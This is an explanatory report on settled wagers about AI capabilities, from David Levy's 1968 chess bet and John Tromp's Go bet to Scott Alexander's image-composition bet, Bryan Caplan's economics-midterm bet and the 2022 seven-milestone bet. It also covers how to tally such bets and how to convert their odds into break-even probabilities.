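# Settled bets on AI capabilities and what they show about skeptics and optimists

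## What counts as a bet on AI, and how to read its odds and sides

In a bet on AI capabilities, two people stake money on whether a computer system will be able to do a stated thing by a stated date. People have made such bets since 1968, when the subject was chess. Later bets concern the board game Go, university exams, research mathematics, driverless cars and economic growth. The optimist bets that AI will reach the ability by the deadline, and the skeptic bets that it will not.

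Enough of these bets have now ended that some people count the results and draw conclusions, for instance that the skeptics always lose. Such a tally appeals to people because of an older idea about betting in general, that someone with money at risk has a reason to drop claims he doesn't believe. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes Alex Tabarrok as saying, "I am for betting because I am against bullshit." His colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, wrote on Econlib (2013) that bets are a very good way to discover what people really think and who is right.

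That argument is about single bets, but two careful people can add up the same bets and get different totals.

### Which bets enter the count

A bet counts here if two identifiable parties agreed to it, each had something to lose, it was about what AI can do by a set deadline, and the outcome is now clear. A deadline is required because without one the skeptic can never win.

A bet counts even if a bettor uses a pseudonym. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (azsantosk, 2023) describes a wager with Michael Vassar, who once headed an early AI research nonprofit, about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Readers can check the bet without knowing azsantosk's legal name because the opponent is a public person, the terms follow a question on the forecasting site Metaculus with one change, and the blogger Zvi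 Mowshowitz agreed to rule on any dispute.

A bet is settled if its terms came true or its deadline passed, and both parties accept that it is over. It is conceded if one of them gave up and paid early. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, bet in March 2025 that AI would not write a top-journal mathematics paper on its own by 2030. He conceded in August 2026, and told Be Giant in *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* that AI had not done it yet but that he expected it to very soon.

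Near-settled bets, which are formally open but leave little doubt about the winner, are harder to classify. In January 2023 Caplan announced in *AI Bet!* that he had bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, that no AI would earn A's on five of six of his economics midterms by January 2029. About three months later, OpenAI's new model GPT-4 got an A on one of them. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan declined to concede and put his chance of winning at 10 to 15%. A bet with much more doubt than that probably shouldn't count as near-settled. A compiler should list near-settled bets in a separate column so that readers who distrust them can exclude them.

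The tally excludes many things that look like bets, including bare predictions. The LessWrong post *2025 in AI predictions* reviewed forecasts about 2025 and found that most of them overestimated AI's progress, so counting them would give skeptics many easy wins. But the post also warns that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. A bare prediction also has no opponent whose contrary view could be scored.

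An offer becomes a bet only when someone accepts it. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher offered to bet $1,000 against $100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive within five years, but the post alone is only a proposal. The essayist Freddie deBoer offered the blogger Scott Alexander a bet on the state of the economy in 2029, and users of Manifold, a site for trading on future events in play money, now trade on who would win if the two had agreed. We may learn something about people from the challenges they refuse, but a refused challenge has no winner to record.

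Prizes come closer to being bets, since real money depends on how well an AI performs. The ARC Prize, for instance, offers $1 million for systems that can solve puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. But its sponsors gain nothing if every entrant fails, and may well hope to pay. So we can't infer much from a prize about whether its sponsor expects anyone to win it.

This report also excludes anonymous trades on prediction markets. Tamay Besiroglu, the AI researcher and entrepreneur who bet against Litt, opened a Manifold market on their bet, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper* (2025), and nearly 300 people have traded in it. Counting each trade would turn one disagreement into hundreds of results with the same outcome. Traders may also buy only because they expect the price to move. Writing on Econlib, Caplan made a related point about the stock market.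 Someone who expects unemployment to fall to 4% has no reason to buy shares if share prices already reflect that fall, but it would make no sense for him to refuse to bet against someone who denies it will happen.

### From odds to probabilities

Suppose Ann bets Ben that an AI will pass some test by 2030, staking $100 to win a profit of $300. If the chance of a pass is *p*, she gains $300 × *p* on average and loses $100 × (1 − *p*). The two amounts are equal when *p* is 100/400, or 25%, which is her break-even probability. In general, a person who stakes *s* to win a profit of *w* breaks even at *s*/(*s* + *w*). Ben, who stakes $300 to win $100, breaks even at a 75% chance that the AI fails.

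So Ann can take this bet even if she thinks she will probably lose it, and people do make such bets. In April 2022, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet that at most one of seven AI milestones would occur by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at 3:1 in their favor. A reader named Tomás B. took the 2026 version and another, Nathan Helm-Burger, took the 2030 version. At the time, Barnett put his chance of losing the 2030 bet above 50%. He made it anyway because, at those odds, he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. A tally correctly records that bet as a loss for the skeptics, but Barnett had thought a loss more likely than a win.

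Ratios such as "3:1" are easy to read backwards, and it is safer to write down both stakes in dollars.

| Skeptic v. optimist | Deadline | Skeptic's stake | Optimist's stake | Optimist breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu v. Tomás B. | January 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| Barnett and Besiroglu v. Helm-Burger | January 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 75% |
| Caplan v. Barnett | January 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% |
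| Litt v. Besiroglu | March 2030 | $750 | $250 | 25% |

The break-even figure also explains why some people turn down bets that seem to follow from their views. The 2022 offer responded to a post claiming a more than 30% chance that very dangerous AI was three to seven years away. One critic of the offer pointed out that a person at 30% has no reason to accept a bet that breaks even at 75%. Barnett answered that the seven milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who thought AGI might be close should think them much more likely than that 30%. His answer is persuasive for the mathematics and coding tests on the list, but weaker for the dish-washing robot and the self-driving car, because several readers thought a dangerous AI might arrive without either.

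The formula doesn't account for when the money is paid. Barnett paid Caplan his $500 in January 2023, six years before the deadline, on terms the two had adjusted for expected inflation. Suppose someone pays $100 today and gets back $200 in six years if he wins. At 5% interest the $100 would have grown to $134, so he needs a 67% chance of winning to match that on average, rather than the 50% the plain formula gives. A reader of the 2022 offer complained that a winning optimist would lock up money for eight years for a 33% return, less than an index fund would pay.

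Small stakes don't always reflect a calculation either. One person who accepted the 2030 offer wrote that he wanted to convince people he took his beliefs seriously, and that the sum would not change his life much. The researcher who challenged Burja said the 10:1 odds were a way to make a small bet interesting. At those odds, the researcher would break even only if AGI had a 91% chance of arriving within five years. When a few hundred dollars are at stake, a break-even probability is a rough limit on what a bettor believes.

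### How much a win proves

Even when a bettor cares only about money, a bet reveals only whether their probability is above or below the price. One reply to the LessWrong question *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%* gives an example in which Alice's probability is 20% and Bob's is 40%. Both would rather bet than decline at any price between those figures. An outsider who sees them bet at 30% learns only that Alice's probability is below 30% and Bob's is above it.

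How far the outcome favors one of them depends on the probabilities they actually held. If Alice gave X 20% and Bob gave it 40%, X happening favors Bob by 40/20, a likelihood ratio of 2. X not happening favors Alice by 80/60, or about 1.3. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand should trust Bob's view twice as much as Alice's after X happens. The ratio would be 40 for a skeptic at 2% and an optimist at 80%, and 1.2 for 45% against 55%, though a plain tally would count each of these as one win.

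*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) compares two forecasts of whether an AI would be able to win IMO gold by 2025. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave it an 8% chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for his warnings about AI, gave it 16%. Christiano worked out in advance how much credit each would get. If it happened, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit", or a factor of two, because his probability was twice Christiano's. If it did not, Christiano would gain only an eighth of a bit, because 92/84 is about 1.1. It happened in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won by a factor of two, though he too had thought the event unlikely. A reader who had put the chance at 30% would have beaten Yudkowsky by almost as much (30/16, or 1.9) as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

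Another reader objected that even a factor of two was too much, since neither man had spent long on the question. Christiano largely agreed and said a bigger portfolio of bets would be better. He and Yudkowsky named no money stake, so the exchange fails the entry rule. That is unfortunate, because few people who bet money publish the probabilities an observer would need.

### Coding the sides

"Skeptic" and "optimist" have to describe a position in one bet, because the same person can take different sides in different bets. Barnett and Besiroglu were the skeptics in 2022, but Besiroglu was the optimist against Litt three years later. Barnett took the optimist's side against Caplan in January 2023 and didn't concede his 2022 bets until that March, so for two months he had open bets on both sides. He had already said in late 2022 that he would probably lose the earlier ones.

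A bettor's reputation as a skeptic is no better a guide, since someone who bets against AI reaching a milestone in five years may only expect it to take ten. In early 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* introduced Litt as someone generally seen as a skeptic and shared a statement in which he said he now expected to lose his bet. According to Be Giant, Litt recalled that when he made the bet, he thought models would do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades.

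The word "optimist" also misleads because it suggests approval of AI. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, the co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, gross world product is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky is the optimist here, but he wanted terms that would cover a catastrophe as well as an AI-driven boom. The person who offered Burja a bet also expects AGI soon, and had left a well-paid industry job to work on making AI safe.

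### The counting unit, and what to write down

The 2022 offer, made in a single blog post, can count as one, two or four wins for the optimists, depending on the unit of counting. It led to two stakes, one with Tomás B. and one with Helm-Burger. These were also two propositions, because a proposition includes its deadline and the deadlines differed, although someone could fairly treat both as one question about one list of milestones. Counting pairs of opposed bettors gives four, because Barnett and Besiroglu each bet against both takers. Barnett and Besiroglu also conceded separately, in March 2023 and December 2023 respectively.

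Counting propositions is the safest way to compare who judged AI better, because everyone who bet on the same side of a proposition wins or loses together. Counting pairs of bettors suits a study of how people behave as bettors. Dollar stakes show who made money, but one large wager can outweigh all the others. Separate propositions can also overlap. For example, azsantosk's bet was about an IMO gold medal, which was also one of the seven milestones of 2022, so the two bets are not fully independent.

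Each entry needs the date of the agreement, the horizon (the time from that date to the deadline), both stakes, the field, the winner, and how and when the bet ended. It should also include any probability that a bettor stated, but only if it dates from the time of the bet. Barnett revised his chances a few months into the 2022 wagers, after scores jumped on one of the mathematics tests, so the revised figures reflect information he didn't have when he made the bets.

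The wording should come from the bettors themselves, because summaries leave out conditions. Short accounts of the Litt bet mention a paper good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, but Besiroglu's version adds that the AI may use at most $100,000 of computing per paper and that Litt is the judge. The entry on how a bet ended also depends on who judged it. Caplan grades the exams in his own bet, though Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok if he thinks the grading is unfair.

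A column for field is useful because a bettor's success in one subject may not carry over to another. Metaculus describes Caplan's public list of wagers as an unbroken winning streak of nearly two decades. Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* counts 24 wins in a row at the time Caplan accepted the exam bet. Caplan had reasoned from the base rate that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise. After GPT-4 got an A, he wrote that base rates had clearly failed him.

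## Bets on chess and Go

The oldest bet in the tally began at a party in Edinburgh in 1968. David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, was in the city for an artificial intelligence workshop and beat John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, in a casual game. McCarthy replied that a program would be able to beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls offering to bet £500 that none would, when his salary was £895 a year. Donald Michie, head of the University of Edinburgh's machine intelligence department, asked to take half the bet. They shook hands on it but wrote nothing down. Levy would win if no program had beaten him by the end of August 1978.

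The stake grew as other people heard about the bet. Seymour Papert of MIT joined for £250 about a year later. He had wanted to give the programmers only five years, but Levy told him that would be unfair to Papert. Ed Kozdrowicki, who worked on a chess program called COKO, added another £250 in the early 1970s. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500, which brought the total to £1,250. Michie also made a side bet that if Levy lost, it would be to a program Michie had helped develop.

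Levy's four opponents all bet on the same proposition, so it counts as one bet, but their time horizons differed a lot. McCarthy gave the programmers ten years, while Michie made his last £250 stake with only about four years left.

### The 1978 match

Levy was in no danger of losing for most of the decade. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes him as seeing no point in a formal match before 1977 because no program was good enough. A writer in Creative Computing (1977) already expected him to win the bet.

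Levy played the deciding match in Toronto against Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion. The program, written by David Slate and Larry Atkin, ran on a mainframe in Minnesota, while Levy sat in a soundproof booth. The match was six games, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so he needed three points to avoid losing.

Levy nearly lost the first game. Levy (1978) wrote in the Spectator that he underestimated a sacrifice and drew only because the program failed to win an ending in which it was three pawns up. He won the next two games with what he called a "do nothing" strategy. Chess 4.7 could calculate short sequences of moves very accurately but couldn't calculate far ahead, so Levy checked for short-term traps, made quiet moves that would matter only much later, and waited for the program to weaken its own position.

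He now needed only half a point from three games, so he experimented in the fourth. He chose a sharp opening, tried to out-calculate the program, and lost. He went back to quiet play in the fifth game and won.

Levy won the match 3½–1½. Some accounts give the score as 4½–1½, but that would require him to have won a sixth game. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* has the moves of all five games, and Levy says in the oral history that he and the program never played a sixth.

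The match began on 26 August and ran into September, past the agreed deadline. This does not change the result of the bet, because Levy had not lost a match by the deadline and did not lose this one.

Three of the four opponents paid, so Levy collected £1,000 of his £1,250. In a February 1979 letter, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy* reprints, he wrote that Michie, McCarthy and Papert had paid promptly but Kozdrowicki had not, despite several calls and letters. The bet still counts as settled, since the other three accepted the result and the letter doesn't mention any dispute about who won.

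### How Levy changed his mind

Levy's victory made him less skeptical. In 1973 he had written that an electronic world champion belonged "only in the pages of a science fiction book". Two months after the match, he wrote in the Spectator that the match had been far harder than he had dreamed possible in 1968, and that a program might well be world champion "within a decade or two". In a 1979 interview with Omni magazine, which appears in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he was "absolutely sure" this would happen, though he would have called the idea nonsense ten years earlier.

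Levy's new forecast was right. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in their 1997 rematch, nineteen years after the Spectator column. But Levy hadn't held to the forecast consistently. In 1996 he told Popular Science that Kasparov could beat Deep Blue 6–0 if he wanted to. Kasparov won that year's match 4–2.

Levy was right about 1978, but his 1973 prediction about whether a machine could ever be champion was wrong. The tally includes only the first prediction because he bet only on that one.

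McCarthy's 1968 forecast was wrong about the method as well as the date. When he sent his check, he told Levy that he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to win the bet for him, but the real progress had come from "brute force" programs, which examine huge numbers of positions without much understanding of any of them.

### Levy's other bets

Levy made at least three more bets about chess programs. In 1979 Dan McCracken, a well-known author of programming textbooks, suggested that Levy wouldn't bet again. Levy thought he could keep beating the programs for another five years, and they bet $1,000 on it. In 1984 he easily beat Cray Blitz, then the computer champion, and won this bet too. He expected a machine to become champion eventually, and saw no contradiction in betting that none would beat him by 1984.

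The other two bets were about the endgame of rook and pawn against rook. In 1974 Levy bet the programmers of the chess program CHAOS $100 that they could not get a computer to play it correctly for both sides within a year. They paid the following year and admitted that the task was so hard they had not started. The result is weak evidence about what computers could do, because the programmers had not tried.

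In 1977 Levy made what he called a similar bet with Vladimir Arlazarov, one of the creators of the Soviet program Kaissa. Levy staked a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and the Soviet endgame expert Yuri Averbakh agreed to judge. About a year later Levy heard that he owed Arlazarov the Scotch. Levy doesn't give the deadline, but if it was a year, as in the CHAOS bet, this is a win for an optimist.

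Arlazarov may also have known much more than Levy did. The Chessprogramming wiki lists a Russian paper from August 1977 on the computer analysis of rook endings. Aaron Futer, who co-wrote it, later worked with Arlazarov on the paper about the analysis that won the bet. If the work was nearly finished when they made the bet, Arlazarov was hardly forecasting.

By 1984 Levy could see that the programs were improving seriously, and he stopped betting. Instead he put up $1,000, and Omni added $4,000, as a prize for the first team whose program beat him in a match. The prize wasn't a bet, so it falls outside the tally, but it led to the match that ended his run. He lost 4–0 to Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, in London on 12 and 13 December 1989.

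Levy had predicted that exact score. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Deep Thought 1989* quotes Peter Jansen, who operated the machine, as saying that the bookmakers' odds before the match strongly favored the human. Although Levy had made money betting against chess programs, he was by then less skeptical of them than the betting public.

### Tromp's bet on Go

After chess, Go looked like a much safer game for a skeptic to bet on. Amateur Go players rise through the kyu grades, which count down to 1-kyu, and then the dan grades, which count up from 1-dan. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan. John Tromp, a Dutch computer scientist who was then 1-kyu, thought the answers too optimistic and wondered whether people would back them with $1,000. According to the British Go Association's *London Open 2010*, he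 offered to bet that no program would defeat him over ten games by the end of 2010, and Cook accepted.

Tromp's position looked strong for nine years. According to computer-go.info, faster computers barely helped because the best programs used methods that gained little from extra speed. That changed in 2006, when researchers began to apply Monte Carlo tree search to Go. With this technique, a program plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to wins. It plays better with more computing power because it can run more of these trial games.

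By 2010 the bettors had to work out terms they had left open in 1997. The original wording allowed any hardware Cook could bring to the playing site, whether a laptop or a roomful of machines. They agreed that Cook would use a computer in the room for the first two games and could connect to a remote one after that. They also cut the match from ten games to seven and gave each side 90 minutes plus overtime, after Tromp rejected a faster schedule.

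The choice of program probably mattered more. Zen, then one of the strongest, had reached 3-dan on the online Go server KGS, which according to computer-go.info implied that it should be able to beat Tromp. But Zen's author declined to let it play. Cook used Many Faces of Go, which was probably weaker, on his laptop. In a poll in the Go forum thread *The Shodan Go Bet* (shapenaji and others, 2010), 22 of 36 voters expected Tromp to win and seven expected the computer to win.

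Tromp won the first four games, on 28 and 29 December 2010, and so won Cook's $1,000. According to the British Go Association, Tromp felt the games had been closer than the score suggested. He wouldn't repeat the bet, because he expected to lose in a couple of years if programs kept improving at the same rate.

About one year later, in January 2012, Tromp played a best-of-five match against Zen over the internet and lost 3–1. *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (American Go E-Journal, 2012) described it as a rerun of the match that had settled the bet. Opinion had also moved, with 24 of 39 voters picking Zen in a second forum poll, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (gogameguru and others).

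Part of the change between the two matches came from switching programs, but Zen had also improved. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) gives its rank on KGS as 3-dan in 2010 and 5-dan in 2012. Readers of that post argued that KGS ranks are about two grades higher than European ones for the same player. If so, Zen would have been about 1-dan by the European standard in 2010, one grade below Tromp, and he might have beaten it too.

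### From the skeptic's win to the machine's win

After a skeptic wins a bet, we can measure how much longer it takes a machine to do what he bet against. We count from the date the bet is settled to the date a program beats the same person or completes the same task.

| Skeptic v. optimist | Made | Settled | Winner | Machine's win | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy v. McCarthy, Michie, Papert and Kozdrowicki | 1968 | 1978 | Skeptic | December 1989 | 11 years |
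| Levy v. CHAOS programmers | 1974 | 1975 | Skeptic | About 1978 | About 3 years |
| Levy v. Arlazarov | 1977 | About 1978 | Optimist | – | – |
| Levy v. McCracken | 1979 | 1984 | Skeptic | December 1989 | 5 to 6 years |
| Tromp v. Cook | 1997 | December 2010 | Skeptic | January 2012 | 1 year |

The skeptics won four of these five bets, but Levy was the skeptic in four of them. Two of the gaps also end with the same defeat by Deep Thought. The table has no bet on the best-known Go match, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in 2016, because no wager on it between named people seems to be documented well enough to count. Checkers and poker are missing for the same reason.

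The gap also helps show how wrong the losing optimists were. McCarthy allowed ten years, but it took twenty-one, about twice as long. Cook allowed about fourteen years, and it took about fifteen. In a plain tally, both count as losses for the optimist, but Cook judged the pace of progress quite well.

The measure is imperfect because it depends on when someone arranges a match. Levy says he had no serious challengers between Cray Blitz and the Deep Thought team, so a program might have been able to beat him before 1989.

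The human opponent's strength also changes over time. Levy gave up competitive chess in 1978 and was out of practice by 1989, although he thought Deep Thought was stronger than he had ever been. Tromp improved from 1-kyu when he made the bet in 1997 to 2-dan when he played the match in 2010, so a program that could have beaten him in 1997 might still have lost Cook his $1,000.

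## Bets on language, images and exams

Matches settled the chess and Go bets, which left little room to argue about who had won. In 2022 and 2023, people began to bet on systems trained on huge amounts of text and images. To settle these bets, somebody had to judge whether a picture matched its description or whether an exam answer deserved full marks.

### Alexander's image bet

In 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, or prompts. It usually drew the right objects but often combined them wrongly. For example, when the prompt was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. It lacked compositionality, the ability to get both the objects and the relations between them right.

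Scott Alexander wrote on his blog that he expected such problems to go away "with a few months of future research". A reader called Vitor replied that the failures came from the lack of an internal model of the world. To him, truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on it. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the five prompts they agreed on, which asked for these pictures:

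- in stained glass, a library where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- in oils, a factory where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space who holds a fox, with the lipstick on the fox
- as pixel art, a farmer who stands in a cathedral and holds a red basketball

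On June 1, 2025, Alexander would pick the best image model either of them could access, and it would generate ten pictures for each of the five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If they disagreed, the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge.

Three months into the bet, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google had let him try its new model, Imagen, and he wrote that it got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen couldn't be used to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. He added that Google had announced Imagen in May 2022, so a model good enough to win had probably existed before he made the bet.

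Many of Alexander's readers thought the pictures weren't good enough. Edwin Chen, whose company Surge AI employs people to evaluate AI systems, had ten of them rate the pictures. Nine accepted the best picture of the cat. They split five to five on the llama, partly because the object near its tail looked more like a globe than a bell. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer, and most of the basketballs looked orange. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

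The later tests show that progress was uneven. Surge's raters judged the first two models in this table. Alexander judged the third himself, and Gwern confirmed the fourth.

| Prompt | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven with key | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cat in top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama with bell | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
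| Fox with lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
| Farmer with basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Imagen 3 probably met the terms six months early. A LessWrong post, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, gave it four out of five. But Alexander couldn't reach Chen for a ruling, so he let the bet run to its deadline. On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through OpenAI's GPT-4o, which got all five right on the first try. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

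Vitor conceded, so the bet counts as settled, but he objected to how Alexander had behaved. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, Alexander admitted that he had slightly changed the terms to suit the models' limits, claimed victory, withdrawn the claim and claimed victory again, all without consulting Vitor. He apologized. In his victory post he had written that the two had agreed to use robots, so even a bettor's own account can need checking against his opponent's. Secondhand accounts can be even less reliable. For example, Surge's 2022 article wrongly gives the stake as $3,000.

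Alexander won the bet, but his original forecast was too optimistic. He had expected the problem to go away within months, and it took two and a half to three years. He still won because the bet allowed three years. Forecasters also expected a win too early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that Chen would declare the bet won in 2023. Chen didn't, because DALL-E 3 had passed only two prompts.

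The bettors' deeper disagreement was about whether such systems understand what they draw, and the result is weaker evidence on that question. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of current AI methods, agreed that Alexander had won but denied, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, that five correct pictures showed mastery of compositionality. The prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

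But Marcus's new scene was much harder than the prompts in the bet. He also found that GPT-4o could draw a scene closer to those prompts in difficulty, in which a scientist in a nightclub held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander replied that the model also succeeded on other prompts about as hard as the original five. Memorization therefore seems unlikely to explain the win. Marcus has a stronger case about "mastery", since Alexander himself had published a complicated prompt that GPT-4o got wrong. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, and offered Alexander a new bet.

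### Caplan's midterms

Bryan Caplan's bet with Matthew Barnett began after Caplan tested ChatGPT in January 2023 on the midterm from his fall 2022 labor economics course. Alex Tabarrok had assured him that AI could already beat most of their students, but according to Barnett, ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan took this as a sign that AI enthusiasts picked out the best results. Barnett thought a D was remarkable for a kind of program that could barely understand English ten years earlier, and he challenged Caplan to bet on future exams.

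Under Caplan's published terms, Barnett picks the AI that must get the five A's. It may take each of Caplan's six most recent midterms only once, and an A- counts as an A. If Barnett appeals an exam or its grading, an arbiter (Tabarrok or another economist both bettors accept) can exclude that exam and replace it with an older one. If the arbiter excludes more than four exams, the bet is canceled and Barnett gets his $500 back.

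OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and a reader ran the same midterm through it. Caplan gave it 73 out of 100. An A started at 60, and only three students had done better. Barnett ran the exam separately, tried to copy Caplan's strict grading, and gave GPT-4 66, also an A. In both runs it got the same basic question wrong. The correct answer was that if the government licenses car mechanics without improving their work, the supply of mechanics falls and their wages rise.

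Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. If each of six exams had a 50% chance of an A, the chance of at least five A's would be 7 in 64, or about 11%. Caplan would then have had an 89% chance of winning a bet made at even odds. After one exam, he put that chance at only 10 to 15%.

Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had memorized the answers, since he had published them on his blog. Friends who knew the field told him the training data was too old for that. To check, he gave it an exam from a course he had never taught before, so no earlier exams from it existed. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class.

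GPT-4 could not have memorized answers to the new exam, but it may still have benefited from Caplan's writing. One question asked about his essay on unpaid internships, which GPT-4 may well have seen in training. Students could read the essay too, so this hardly makes the grade unfair. Some readers thought the grading was biased against the AI, objecting that Caplan took off points when its answer did not reflect his low opinion of a universal basic income.

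After the result, Caplan said in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023) that it was "a reasonable forecast" that he would lose and that he was just hoping to get lucky. He attributed his long winning streak to "almost always betting against drama". He now expected larger and earlier economic effects from AI, but not necessarily huge ones.

There seems to be no record of Caplan formally conceding. He had a financial reason to wait, because Barnett paid in advance and inflation reduces the real value of what Caplan will owe. Barnett has little reason to hurry either, since the AI gets only one attempt at each exam and later models should do better.

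The bet is therefore nearly settled. If an AI had a 90% chance of an A on each exam, independently, it would get at least five A's 89% of the time. In 2023, Caplan estimated his own chances of winning at about what they would be against such an AI, and much stronger models have appeared since. He could still win if his future exams were unusually hard for AI, but that seems unlikely.

### The seven milestones of 2022

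Barnett was a skeptic in the third bet. In 2022, he and Besiroglu offered to bet that at most one of seven milestones would occur by the deadline. Their two opponents were Tomás B., who took the 2026 version at even odds, and Helm-Burger, who took the 2030 version at 3:1. Tomás B. noted that he was the only person to take the even-odds bet, but wrote, "still I foolishly think I will win."

An optimist could think each of the seven milestones unlikely and still have good reason to bet, because any two were enough to win. If the milestones were independent and equally likely, each would need only a 23% chance of happening by 2026 for the even-odds bet to break even. For the 2030 bet, the figure would be 34%. The chances actually needed were somewhat higher, because progress in AI tends to bring several milestones closer at once.

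Barnett began to doubt the bet within months. One milestone required a model to score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as very difficult. After Google's Minerva model scored about 50% in June 2022, he downloaded the problems and found that many needed only a standard formula. He also noticed that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, by then an old and small model. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030.

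An opponent offered to replace MATH with something harder and bet again, but Barnett declined because he didn't want to be careless twice. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that commissioned forecasts for MATH and MMLU, another test on the list, had also badly underestimated progress in the first year.

Barnett later posted a retrospective under his and Besiroglu's original offer, calling the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. He mainly faulted himself for not looking closely at the tests or extending the existing trends. He defended only the part about the dishwashing robot. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that he and Besiroglu would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the tests.

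He conceded on March 16, 2023, two days after the release of GPT-4. He hadn't lost yet, but he thought he very probably would, and that if he won, it would probably be on a technicality. People were already declaring victory over him, and he didn't look forward to years of that. One of the winners accepted the money but kept the option of returning it if the world turned out unexpectedly well. Besiroglu conceded on December 23, 2023, and the note recording this gives no reason.

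### What had happened by January 2026

Because both skeptics conceded early, nobody ruled on whether the milestones were met. The table below applies the 2022 terms to what was public on January 1, 2026.

| Milestone | Met by January 1, 2026? |
|---|---|
| Over 90% on MATH, without a calculator | Yes, in 2024 |
| Gold medal at the IMO | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Probably not |
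| Over 80% on the hardest APPS coding problems | No qualifying score seems to exist |
| A training run of over 10^30 operations or $1 billion | Probably not |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes | No |
| Under one major mistake per 100,000 miles for Tesla's driving system | No |

On this reading, the optimists would have won both bets in July 2025 even if nobody had conceded. They would have met only the two milestones they needed, both in mathematics.

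**MATH.** In May 2024 Google reported that a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro specialized for mathematics had scored 91.1% on MATH without outside tools. The model produced many solutions to each problem and selected among them, which the bet's terms allowed.

A skeptic could have disputed this result. The terms excluded results from models that had seen the test problems in training, and one reader of the offer cited a 2024 paper as evidence that this had happened with MATH. In that paper, models did worse when researchers changed the numbers in the problems. Other readers answered that changing the numbers can make a problem harder, since problem writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. They also cited a new set of simpler math problems on which the leading models did about as well as on the old set. The objection seems weak, but if it had succeeded, the skeptics would have won the 2026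 bet.

The olympiad milestone is safer because the 2025 problems were new. Barnett had suggested in his retrospective that Paul Christiano, whose criteria the bet used, may have exaggerated how hard it is to win a gold medal.

**MMLU** is a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects, from high school to professional level. When GPT-4 averaged 86.4% in March 2023, one reader declared the milestone met. Barnett pointed out that the terms required more than 80% in every subject. Later models averaged over 90%, but some of the official answers are wrong. In 2024 researchers checked a sample of the virology questions and found errors in more than half of them, so an AI that knew virology perfectly would probably miss the 80% target in that subject.

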